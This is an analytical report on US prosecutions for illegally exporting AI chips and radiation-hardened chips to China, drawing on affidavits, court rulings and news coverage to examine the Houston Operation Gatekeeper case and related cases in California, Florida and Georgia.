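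In 2015 and 2016, Peter Zuccarelli, who ran a small company in Texas, received orders through a partner from customers in the Chinese and Russian space programs, along with about $1.5 million to fill them. He bought radiation-hardened chips from American suppliers and certified that his own company was the end user. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits* describes how he then repackaged the chips, declared them as "touch screen parts" and shipped them out of the country without licenses. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to smuggle and illegally export the chips in violation of IEEPA.

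Shih's case was more elaborate and produced the most case law. He was working with engineers in Chengdu on microwave amplifier chips for a Chinese state-owned company that develops weapons. He used an associate, Kiet Mai, as the apparent customer to have the chips made by Cree, an American manufacturer. Shih filled in Cree's export questionnaire in Mai's name, stating that the chips were not subject to export controls and would not leave the country. Mai obtained a login for Cree's design software, and Shih shared it with the engineers in China. In December 2013, Cree shipped Mai's company four finished wafers, the discs from which individual chips are cut. The wafers went on to China early the next year.

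A jury convicted Shih on all 18 counts in 2019, but the trial judge threw out the charge of exporting without a license. The relevant ECCNs covered chips "rated for operation" above certain frequencies and power levels. Because the EAR elsewhere use "designed or rated," the judge reasoned that "rated" had to mean something other than "designed," and he took it to mean that somebody had tested the finished chip. Nobody had tested these chips before export, so on his reading they needed no license.

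The judge also threw out the conspiracy conviction but restored it on reconsideration. The conspirators had also planned to export the chips without filing Electronic Export Information, which was illegal whether or not the chips needed a license.

The appeals court reversed the acquittal in 2023. Hurwitz found that "rated" ordinarily means designed for a given performance, and that some repetition in the regulations was better than the "gaping loophole" created by the trial judge's interpretation. Under that interpretation, an exporter could have designed a restricted chip, simulated its performance, shipped it freely and tested it abroad. The appeals court's reasoning helps prosecutors in AI chip cases, where the controls also depend on technical thresholds, although few defendants could plausibly dispute that an H100 meets them.

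### Old methods and larger quantities

Nearly every step alleged in Houston has a counterpart in these cases. Zuccarelli's "touch screen parts" served the same purpose as the "adapters" on the 2025 shipping papers, and Mai posed as a domestic customer, as a straw purchaser of servers might. Shipping through a third country recurs most often. In 2011 a New York man and his company pleaded guilty to conspiring to send computers to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, according to ICE's *New York resident and his company plead guilty to conspiracy* (2011). Super Micro's goods had taken the same route ten years before.

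The AI chip cases involve much larger quantities. Yan's 22 chips would have cost $814,000, or $37,000 each, nearly five times the $7,800 price of an A100 in Fox's affidavit. But an AI developer needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and the New Jersey pallet alone held 85.

Some earlier cases involved large sums. Alexander Brazhnikov, who ran four electronics exporters in New Jersey, pleaded guilty in 2015 to smuggling $65 million worth of components that went to Russian military and security services, as ICE's *New Jersey man admits smuggling $65 million in sensitive electronics* (2015) reports. He used nearly 2,000 shipments, averaging about $33,000 each, according to The Moscow Times' *New Jersey Man Admits to Smuggling $65 Million in Electronics to Russia* (2015).

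The type of product also affects how hard a case is to prove. Few people have a use for a radiation-hardened chip, so an odd buyer stands out, and an undercover agent can pose as one of the few possible suppliers. Thousands of ordinary businesses buy GPU servers, so a dealer who receives a large order has less reason to be suspicious, and a jury can infer less about the buyer's purpose from the product alone. But moving hardware by the pallet leaves more invoices, freight records and bank transfers for investigators to follow. The computer cases of the 1990s are better precedents in this respect than the military chip cases, because IBM and Sun were also selling commercial machines that were legal to sell to some customers but not others.

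### Prison terms

| Defendant | Conviction | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Yan | Guilty plea | About 12 months | Department of Justice |
| Daofu Zhang and Xianfeng Zuo | Guilty pleas | 15 months each | Department of Justice |
| Peter Zuccarelli | Guilty plea | 46 months and a $50,000 fine | Department of Justice |
| Yi-Chi Shih | Jury verdict | 63 months in 2021, raised to 85 in 2023 | Hurwitz |

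Kiet Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Audacy's *Hollywood Hills man sentenced to 7 years for illegal exports*. Six defendants are too few for a reliable average, but those who pleaded guilty and went to prison served roughly one to four years, and the one who went to trial got seven. All of these sentences are far below the 20 years that ECRA now allows. The Connecticut sentences may be short because agents made the arrests before any real chips changed hands.

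The reason for an export control can greatly affect the sentencing range, as Shih's two sentencings show. Federal judges start from advisory guidelines, which assign each offense a level and convert it into a range of months. Illegal exports start at level 26 if the defendant evaded national security controls, and otherwise usually at 14. At the first sentencing, with the license charge gone, the judge declined to use level 26. The resulting range was 46 to 57 months, and he sentenced Shih above it. After the reversal, he applied level 26, which with other adjustments produced a range of 97 to 120 months, and sentenced Shih below it.

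Shih appealed again, arguing that the controls on his chips served foreign policy and that his conduct was less serious than the nuclear and terrorism offenses at the same level. In *United States v. Shih*, Hurwitz (2024) upheld the sentence because BIS listed national security among its reasons for controlling the chips. He also relied on a 1997 case about computer equipment bound for Libya, in which another appeals court did not require prosecutors to prove that the specific goods threatened the United States. A defendant in an AI chip case would therefore gain little by arguing that the GPUs were harmless, but might have a better argument for level 14 if BIS had not listed national security as a reason for the control.

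Neither of the guideline's starting levels depends on the value of the goods, so Zuccarelli's $1.5 million of chips and a GPU operation a hundred times larger start at the same level if the same kind of control applies.

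## Investigating a smuggling ring: Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is the federal investigation that led to the Houston charges against Alan Hsu, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, announced it on December 8, 2025. He called Hsu's arrest and conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

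Hsu pleaded guilty, and the account of his role comes largely from reporters' descriptions of his plea agreement. Gong and Yuan deny the charges against them, which are based on affidavits by two BIS agents, O'Neill and Fox. The affidavits don't name the companies involved, but The Wire China, a business news outlet, has identified most of them from later court documents and corporate records.

### Hao Global's purchases

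Hsu, a naturalized US citizen who lives near Houston, founded Hao Global in 2014. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that the company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying restricted chips while operating from a vacant office suite. The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina.

In the first deal, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards with eight GPUs each for $10.8 million, or $22,500 for each of the 480 GPUs. The Wire China reports that Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He also acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a license. Such a statement helps prosecutors because the person who signed it can hardly claim ignorance of the rule.

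On November 12, 2024, Hsu traveled to North Carolina to inspect the boards. His shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers." A logistics company trucked them to New York, flew them to Singapore later that month, and then took them to Hong Kong.

The second deal was for Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company at the center of both affidavits. On January 15, 2025, it wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which would carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The matching payments are unusually clear evidence that Fortune Global was behind the order. Most of the money was harder to trace because Chinese buyers paid Hsu through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to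 send AI chips to China*.

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether the company should have checked more carefully. It's a fair question, since a visit to Hao Global's office might have raised doubts about a $10.8 million order.

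### Atlanta and the New York warehouses

On February 24, 2025, BIS agents stopped the first delivery of the second order in Atlanta. Covering Katy News describes it as 32 chips, but The Wire China reports that it was to consist of 32 baseboards, which could hold 256 GPUs. CyberScoop also mentions baseboards, so the larger quantity is more likely. At the order's average price, 32 boards would cost about $5.9 million.

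Agents could have arrested Hsu at that point, since they had restricted goods and false shipping information, probably enough to charge one attempted export. But he remained free until May, and his next shipment connected him to a much larger operation. On March 14 he scheduled another pickup at Lenovo's distribution center, and the GPUs reached a logistics company's warehouse in New York the next day.

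It is unclear whether agents deliberately let Hsu continue. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes a year-long investigation, which would put its start around the end of 2024, before the Atlanta detention. If the delay was deliberate, it did harm, since GPUs Hsu bought from Lenovo ultimately reached China and Hong Kong, according to Fox.

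The New York warehouse worked for a Chinese logistics firm, whose orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Whenever a shipment arrived, the firm sent "engineers" to test and inspect it. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired these men and that their real job was to hide Nvidia's name. Gong is a former IBM engineer whose Brooklyn company provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

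He allegedly ran the work through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses." Gong posted addresses and dates, while a user called "4.32" gave labeling instructions. On April 29, that user asked for a GPU's measurements so that two labels could cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. By that evening, the workers had finished a batch of 60 units, apparently baseboards.

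The new labels described the products as adapters and carried the brand name SANDKYAN. Agents searched public sources and found no brand or company by that name. One set of labels listed China as the country of origin, and another listed Taiwan.

Trucks then took every shipment to a second New York warehouse, which a shipping company leased. Between March 12 and May 13, the shipping company declared exports of "adapter" products to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. In the filings, it stated that the goods needed no license and left the ECCN blank. Both agents call leaving the field blank a concealment tactic, though an exporter of real adapters might also do so.

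The named exporter, a Colorado company, is more suspicious. Its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and the contact person on its shipping documents worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. The Wire China identifies that company as Shengda, the apparent controller of Fortune Global.

### The tip and the undercover visit

On May 10, 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. Neither affidavit identifies the original source. That day, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company, who said that the warehouse held 14 pallets, that 26 more were on the way, and that two "engineers" would arrive on May 12.

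Agents could have taken the 14 pallets immediately, but the owners could then have said that the goods were for an American customer. The agents waited two days, which allowed them to watch the concealment happen.

A Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse on May 12, while two men put SANDKYAN labels over the Nvidia ones. One of them, whom the affidavits call Engineer-1, explained that they had to cover the original labels for "export purposes." The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products. Engineer-1 replied that the products had no problems, and he would not discuss the export problems.

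The conversation undermined the testing story and linked the false labels to an export, and it took place before anyone knew the government was watching. It was weaker evidence of what the organizers knew, because Engineer-1 was a hired worker.

The undercover agent came back the next day with a colleague and found the first pallets relabeled and more goods delivered. Agents then moved all the GPUs to a government-controlled warehouse without revealing to the owners who had taken them.

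They had at least two other options. They could have followed the pallets to Toronto and perhaps on to Hong Kong, which would have given them direct proof of the destination. But they would have risked losing equipment worth more than $30 million once it left the country. A formal detention notice would have kept the goods just as safe but told the owners that they were dealing with the government.

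No one told the owners that the pallets had been removed, and they concluded that the undercover agent was a thief. At 10:44 that night, Gong told two workers to "continue tomorrow," which suggests he did not know the pallets were gone.

### The $1 million payment

Over the following week, people claimed the goods were theirs. Some called the government-controlled warehouse about the missing equipment, and a second Colorado company sent a legal demand letter to the owner of the New Jersey warehouse.

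On May 16, someone added Engineer-1 to another group chat, whose name included both Fortune Global's name and "New York Equipment Label Changing Service." Its members pressed him to find surveillance footage and the license plates of the vehicles that had taken the servers. Gong was also in the chat, which links him to the customer but does not prove he knew the customer lacked a license.

On May 20, the logistics company's representative gave the undercover agent contact details for a man whom Fox calls Co-conspirator-4 and associates with Fortune Global or Shengda. He offered to pay for the goods, and the two settled on $1 million, to be sent to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. He also asked the agent to write a fake invoice so that an American company could justify the payment, and he insisted on an inspection first.

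The payment by itself proves little, because paying to recover property you believe was stolen is not an export crime. But it forced Co-conspirator-4 to name six inspectors, at least four of whom turned out to work for Yuan's company, Asiacom Americas. If agents had answered the demand letter by asking for proof of ownership, they would probably have received paperwork from a lawyer and might never have learned the inspectors' names. Using a Houston account may also have helped prosecutors bring the case there, since federal crimes generally must be tried in a district where some part of the crime took place.

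Fox says Yuan joined the conspiracy on May 21, when a colleague invited him to a group chat about recovering the equipment. The chat included two senior employees of Asiacom's Beijing parent company and representatives of Fortune Global and Shengda. One of the Beijing employees described Fortune Global as a "best friend" that had helped the company a lot. When another member asked whether Asiacom could provide the money, Yuan replied that $1 million was a large and difficult sum.

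Two days later, the Shengda employee asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not tell the undercover agent where the merchandise was going or mention China. "Alright," he replied. This is probably the most damaging message from before the government revealed itself. It suggests that Yuan knew the goods had a Chinese connection worth hiding, but a jury would still have to decide whether he knew somebody planned to export them illegally.

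The inspection took place on May 27, with undercover agents present and investigators watching on surveillance cameras. The six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against a list. They also carried photographs of Nvidia labels and of boards with SANDKYAN labels. Their list and BIS's later count use different terms, but the quantities correspond closely:

| Inspectors' list | BIS's count |
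|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 Nvidia baseboards with altered labels |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of 10 H200s each |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Super Micro servers |

Both columns add up to 179 items. The match suggests that the 23 boards BIS could not identify were A100s, and that whoever wrote the list knew what the falsely labeled goods were. Nobody working from that list could plausibly claim to think they were collecting adapters. BIS valued the goods at about $30.3 million.

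After the inspection, Co-conspirator-4 sent screenshots of a wire transfer, and the undercover agent confirmed the money had arrived. The agent then said it was too late in the day to load the cargo. When three semi-trucks came for it the next morning, BIS agents openly detained everything.

Agents could have let the trucks leave, which might have led them to another warehouse but would have required tracking three trucks full of GPUs. They also could have arrested the inspectors on the spot. They did neither, and Yuan and his colleagues kept discussing the problem in writing. One member of the group ordered the others to "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone," but investigators evidently obtained the messages anyway.

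### The cover story

On June 3, BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer from a Chinese firm who had waited outside the warehouse on both days. BIS could have moved directly to forfeiture, but it asked for documents first, which gave the owners a chance to produce genuine ones. According to Fox, the owners instead began planning to produce false ones.

On June 6, one of Yuan's colleagues posted a document about how to present Asiacom Americas as the customer. It described the second Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and proposed giving it a simple website. Once the group had settled on a chain of sales, someone would have to create the missing contracts and invoices.

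The document also noted that the group could not explain 100 H200 cards that belonged to another owner. An invoice that agents had found on one of the pallets listed the same quantity and named an Australian company as the buyer. Some of the goods in New Jersey may therefore have belonged to a customer other than Fortune Global.

Yuan's messages are more ambiguous than the document. On May 28, he asked how Fortune Global was connected to the goods and wanted to prepare a response "based on the facts." On June 7, he warned that if the papers now named Asiacom as the client, the dates would be wrong and the manipulation would be obvious. Fox reads this warning as an admission that Asiacom was not the customer. A defense lawyer could argue that Yuan was giving his colleagues reasons to abandon the lie, though he had stayed in the discussion for more than a week by then.

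### The cooperating witness and the second batch

Agents had also approached an employee of Asiacom Americas, who agreed to provide information. According to Fox, this cooperating witness had no criminal record and received neither money nor leniency. The witness was seeking permanent residency in the United States, which the defense could present as a motive to please the government.

On May 28, the witness told agents that the company's office in Sterling, Virginia, was storing Nvidia GPUs. These were the 85 A100s that BIS opened in June. A Singapore company had bought them from a Massachusetts dealer, which also appeared as the seller on two bills of lading from the New Jersey warehouse.

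Agents let the witness follow the instructions from Shenzhen instead of seizing the GPUs in Virginia, where they would have found boxes of Nvidia products in an IT company's offices. On May 30, the witness removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to agents. Yuan allegedly objected to attaching false labels, but the evidence is secondhand. A colleague reported that Yuan was worried about "problems," which the witness took to mean that the labels would look suspicious.

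On June 2, the witness opened a package from Hong Kong and found hundreds of SANDKYAN labels identical to those in New Jersey, which tied the Virginia goods to the earlier operation. Another company picked up the GPUs the same day, and agents tracked them to a New Jersey warehouse where someone had already put false labels on them.

On June 3, agents visited that warehouse under the pretext of industry outreach. Employees told them that the warehouse handled only imports and that a customer needed temporary storage. Agents also found that the Shengda employee had used a Chinese passport at the German consulate in China to register the German company named on the packing slip.

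After the visit, the shipment suddenly had a new freight agent, new paperwork and a new destination, Taipei. The visit may have alarmed the people behind the shipment, but their reaction gave agents two conflicting sets of documents for the same 85 GPUs. BIS detained the shipment on June 6, two days before its flight. Once the GPUs had left the country, BIS would probably have had to rely on foreign officials to recover them. The day after the detention, a colleague left Yuan a voice message telling him to drop a matter involving merchandise that had become "too risky."

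### Arrests, pleas and a postponed trial

The arrests took place over more than six months. Hsu was arrested in May 2025, according to Ganjei. On May 29, agents arrested Engineer-1 for entering the country illegally from Mexico. They could have tried to charge him with smuggling, but he was probably more useful as a witness. He described four or five relabeling jobs for Gong, who paid him in cash or by check and let him use a car to get to them. He belonged to both of the group chats that O'Neill quotes, and agents may well have obtained them through his arrest.

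Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and what the U.S. Attorney's Office calls "unlawful export activities." The second charge is probably the false export information offense under section 305, which has a similar title and the same five-year maximum that Covering Katy News reports for the charge. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the government and stayed free on bond, with sentencing set for February 18, 2026. His plea agreement included a warning that he could lose his citizenship and face deportation.

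Agents arrested Yuan in Virginia on November 28 and Gong in New York on December 3. Waiting that long was risky because Yuan, a Canadian citizen, or Gong, a Chinese citizen, might have left the country. But prosecutors had Hsu's guilty plea and his promise to cooperate before they charged the other two, and his court records remained sealed until December 8.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt had scheduled their jury trial for June 15, 2026, but postponed it without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (June 16, 2026) reports that the postponement order also ended, at least temporarily, a dispute over White House communications.

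### Reconciling the figures

Officials and reporters have given several figures for the size of the operation. Three are close to $50 million but measure different things: the money Hao Global received, the chips that reached China and the property the government seized. The Washington Times (2025) notes that the seizure figure includes cash as well as Nvidia products.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
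|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million, or 7,032 GPUs | Everything Hao Global agreed to buy | Click2Houston |
| At least $60 million | GPUs Hao Global bought from Lenovo | Fox |
| $53 million | What Hao Global paid | Covering Katy News |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global from China | U.S. Attorney's Office |
| About $50 million | Chips that reached China | Click2Houston |
| About $100 million | Chips that agents kept from going overseas | KEDT |
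| More than $50 million | Nvidia products and cash that the government seized | The Washington Times |

The $160 million in actual and attempted exports that the government attributes to Hsu is therefore the value of his purchase agreements, and he paid only about a third of that. The two orders described above total $66.4 million and 2,880 GPUs. More than 4,000 of the GPUs in the overall count must belong to other orders, about which little is public.

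Fox's $60 million is higher than the $53 million in payments, perhaps because Hao Global had not finished paying for some of its purchases. The $100 million in stopped exports was probably mostly chips that Hsu never received, since he had not paid for them. Covering Katy News reports that law enforcement stopped all $160 million, but that cannot be right if, as the same article states, about $50 million worth reached China.

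Much of the seized property may not have been Hsu's, so its value cannot simply be subtracted from his total. At least some of the $30.3 million in equipment from New Jersey came from the Massachusetts dealer. Together, the New Jersey equipment, the 85 A100s, the $1 million payment and the estimated value of the Atlanta shipment account for about $38 million of the seizures, leaving at least $12 million unexplained.

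The affidavits connect Gong and Yuan most directly to the $30.3 million in New Jersey goods, and Yuan also to the $663,000 pallet from Virginia. Bloomberg Tax says both men were indicted for transporting $160 million in processors, but that figure comes from Hsu's case.

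## Charging resellers and shell companies in California and Florida

Prosecutors in Los Angeles announced two AI chip arrests in August 2025, four months before the Houston case became public. That case, one in Tampa and a later one in Los Angeles all concern small American companies that allegedly bought restricted GPUs and sent them to China, first shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. A genuine customer in those countries could usually receive such GPUs without a license, so prosecutors have to show what the sellers knew about the onward shipment to China.

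### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals, with violating ECRA, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Prosecutors allege that the pair's company, ALX Solutions in El Monte, east of Los Angeles, sent GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a license between October 2022 and July 2025. The department did not say how many chips were involved or who sold them to ALX.

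The goods included H100s, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, which draws on court documents. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* also lists the RTX 4090, a card Nvidia sells mainly for gaming. Exporting the H100 to China has required a license since the first chip rule took effect. That rule covered only chips with fast data transfer, which the RTX 4090 lacks, so ALX could probably have sent RTX 4090s to China lawfully until the second rule took effect in November 2023.

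Much of the case came from export records, business records and company websites, which investigators used to identify a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders move other people's goods and have no obvious use for H100s, so the actual customer was presumably someone else.

The payments suggested who the real buyers were. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid ALX. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. It is hard to see why an honest exporter would never be paid by any listed recipient, though it might occasionally have a customer whose affiliate pays the bill.

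Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labeled the December 2024 shipment. According to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories*, ALX declared the cargo as ordinary video cards that needed no license. This helps the prosecution because someone who was really selling H100s to a Malaysian customer would have had little reason to lie about what they were.

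Shortly before announcing the arrests, agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say that Geng and Yang had exchanged messages about sending restricted chips through Malaysia to evade US export law. If the messages are that clear, they supply most of what an ECRA charge requires, since they show the chips' real destination and that the defendants knew the plan was illegal. ALX's founding shortly after the license requirement began is much weaker evidence, because a legitimate business could also have opened then, when demand for GPUs was growing.

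A magistrate judge released Geng, a permanent resident, on $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang, who had overstayed her visa. Neither entered a plea that day. At least one of them has probably been convicted since. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal court in California's Central District, which includes Los Angeles, sentenced a Chinese national on June 12, 2026, for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The ALX case is the only known one that matches that court, crime and nationality.

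### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy GPUs for China. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. A grand jury indicted Ho and Li along with Jing Chen, a Chinese national on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, an Alabama dealer who allegedly supplied some of the chips. Agents arrested all four in November 2025.

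The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a conspiracy that began in September 2023 and used routes through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two of its four exports allegedly delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

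The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, probably less than the goods were worth. At the $7,800 per A100 in Fox's affidavit, the 400 A100s would come to about $3.1 million, leaving less than $800,000 for everything else. The 50 H200s alone would have cost about $1.15 million at the roughly $23,000 per GPU in Hsu's second order from Lenovo. Either the buyers had not yet paid in full for the last two shipments, or some of the money came by another route.

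All four defendants face one count of conspiring to violate ECRA and one of conspiring to launder money. The remaining counts differ considerably:

| Defendant | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brian Raymond | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cham Li | 1 | 1 | None |
| Jing Chen | 1 | 1 | None |

Ho's four ECRA counts match the number of exports, so prosecutors probably connect Ho to every export and each of the other defendants to only one or two. Most of the laundering counts are also against Ho, and Li and Chen face none beyond the conspiracy charge.

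Raymond's legal position differs from that of the other three because his alleged role was selling GPUs inside the United States. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. The technology site techyes reports that Janford paid his company nearly $2 million, about half of the money that arrived from China, and that the buyers used fake contracts and shipping letters.

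Those sales needed no license. To convict Raymond, prosecutors must prove that he knew the chips were bound for illegal export. As a licensed dealer in Nvidia hardware, he almost certainly knew about the restrictions on China, and a real estate company is an unusual buyer of server GPUs. These facts are suspicious but don't prove that he knew of a plan to export the chips illegally. Lenovo also sold 60 baseboards to a company with a vacant office, and nobody has charged it. The fake documents could help Raymond if the buyers used them to deceive him.

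Raymond lost a job offer because of his arrest, before any court had considered the evidence. 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* quotes a company he had consulted for as saying that it had withdrawn the offer.

The Justice Department did not explain what first led agents to Janford. The US attorney in Tampa, Gregory Kehoe, hinted at a reason in FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* when he asked why a realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone reading the export declarations could have asked the same question. A front company with "computer" in its name would have attracted less attention.

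The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s but did not list the ten supercomputers, perhaps because agents stopped that export before Janford took delivery. It is unclear how the four defendants have pleaded. In December 2026, EconoTimes still described the prosecutors' claims against Janford as allegations.

### Earthmade Computer

The largest of the three cases concerns Earthmade Computer, a company in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. As a reseller, it had an ordinary reason to buy servers, unlike Janford. A grand jury indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on September 29, 2026, and the indictment became public after his arrest two days later, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026).

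Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 to buy more than $300 million worth of restricted servers and send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allegedly submitted false documents naming permitted customers and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). The three counts are conspiracy to violate ECRA and the EAR, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

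The servers contained restricted Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, but the Justice Department did not identify the servers' manufacturer. Kovar found that Earthmade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro hardware and one from Dell. These listings are weak evidence of where the servers in this case came from, and even weaker evidence of whether the manufacturer knew where they were going.

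Prosecutors allege that Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. They say an alleged co-conspirator later admitted to an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them. If the price of about $281,000 per server was typical, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. That is more than the 7,032 GPUs that Hao Global agreed to buy, most of which it never paid for.

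Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. In the ALX evidence, by contrast, Chinese companies paid and the Southeast Asian recipients did not. Payments from Malaysia are less suspicious for goods that are supposedly staying there, so the bank records alone do not link the sales to China. But shipping companies normally earn money by moving goods, and one that pays tens of millions of dollars for servers is probably buying them for somebody else. The $176 million leaves more than $120 million of the alleged total unaccounted for, which may have come from other customers or from sales in 2023.

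FBI assistant director Roman Rozhavsky said in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but prosecutors described the buyer of the 27 servers only as based in China. They do not have to prove that the government was the customer, since an unlicensed sale to a private Chinese company is equally illegal.

Rozhavsky also thanked private-sector partners, which suggests that a company helped investigators, but officials have not said how the investigation started. The conversation with the Malaysian official suggests that someone in Malaysia was also asking about the servers. Lui's arraignment was due on October 2, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), but his plea is unclear.

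### The failed orders for Thailand

In March 2026 prosecutors in the Northern District of Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta with conspiring to smuggle servers and violate export controls. The suppliers' own checks appear to have prevented the exports.

According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the three began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and divert them to China. That October, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as partial payment.

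The order began to fail when English asked the company to copy Zheng and Kelly on emails about a compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was on the thread. It added that American companies were restricted from selling to businesses headquartered in China. That restriction had applied to these chips for about two months.

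In February the chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user, and the purchase never went through. In April, English tried again with a second Thai company, another signed certification and an order for 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

Investigators have messages that are unusually direct evidence of what the defendants knew. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and called it a banned country for distribution. Within half an hour Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that doing so would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly said he had already told other people similar things, Zheng answered that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them, which is legally incorrect.

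The defendants may still dispute what some of the messages mean. In one group chat, Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors treat this as proof that all three knew the destination, but knowing a price in China does not by itself prove a plan to sell there. Kelly's draft is much harder to explain innocently, although it is stronger evidence against Kelly and Zheng, who exchanged it, than against English.

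Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The government asked the court to hold Zheng without bail. It is unclear how the three defendants later pleaded.

The case suggests that a supplier can stop a diversion by asking simple questions about the customer, but that this may take months. The first order was three months old and English had sent $20 million before the problems became obvious. The failed deals did not deter the group, which was recruiting partners in March and placing another order in April.

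### Proving what the exporter knew

The alleged shipments by ALX, Janford and Earthmade all predate the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. To win an ECRA conviction, prosecutors therefore need evidence of the true destination or customer and of the defendant's knowledge.

Since November 2023, exporting the chips to customers headquartered in China has required a license, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the chips were sent on to China. This probably helps most in the ALX and Janford cases, where money came directly from China. It helps less where Malaysian shipping companies made the payments, because prosecutors would first have to show whose money it was.

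The co-conspirator's statement to the Malaysian official indicates that 27 servers reached a Chinese buyer, but it does not show that Lui knew they would when they left California. He could claim that his customers deceived him. The statement may also be inadmissible against him at trial. Courts admit a co-conspirator's out-of-court statement against a defendant only if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to advance it, and an admission to an official does not obviously advance a conspiracy. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the co-conspirator testified, or if prosecutors could show that Lui knew the export documents were false.

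The ALX messages and the Georgia texts do not have this weakness, because the defendants wrote them before or during the alleged schemes. In Tampa, the fake contracts may be the most useful evidence, because a person who creates a contract for a sale that never happened knows that the stated customer is not the real one. Prosecutors still have to connect each defendant to the documents.

The smuggling counts in the Tampa and Earthmade cases give prosecutors a fallback if the jury doubts the China connection. They also provide a firmer basis for the laundering charges. The original ALX complaint charged only ECRA violations, so it depended more on proving the true destination.

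Lui faces no separate ECRA count for an individual shipment. To convict him of conspiracy, the jury would have to find that he willfully agreed to export servers illegally, but it would not have to trace all $300 million worth of them to China. The total matters more for a fine or forfeiture.

### US criminal cases to December 2026

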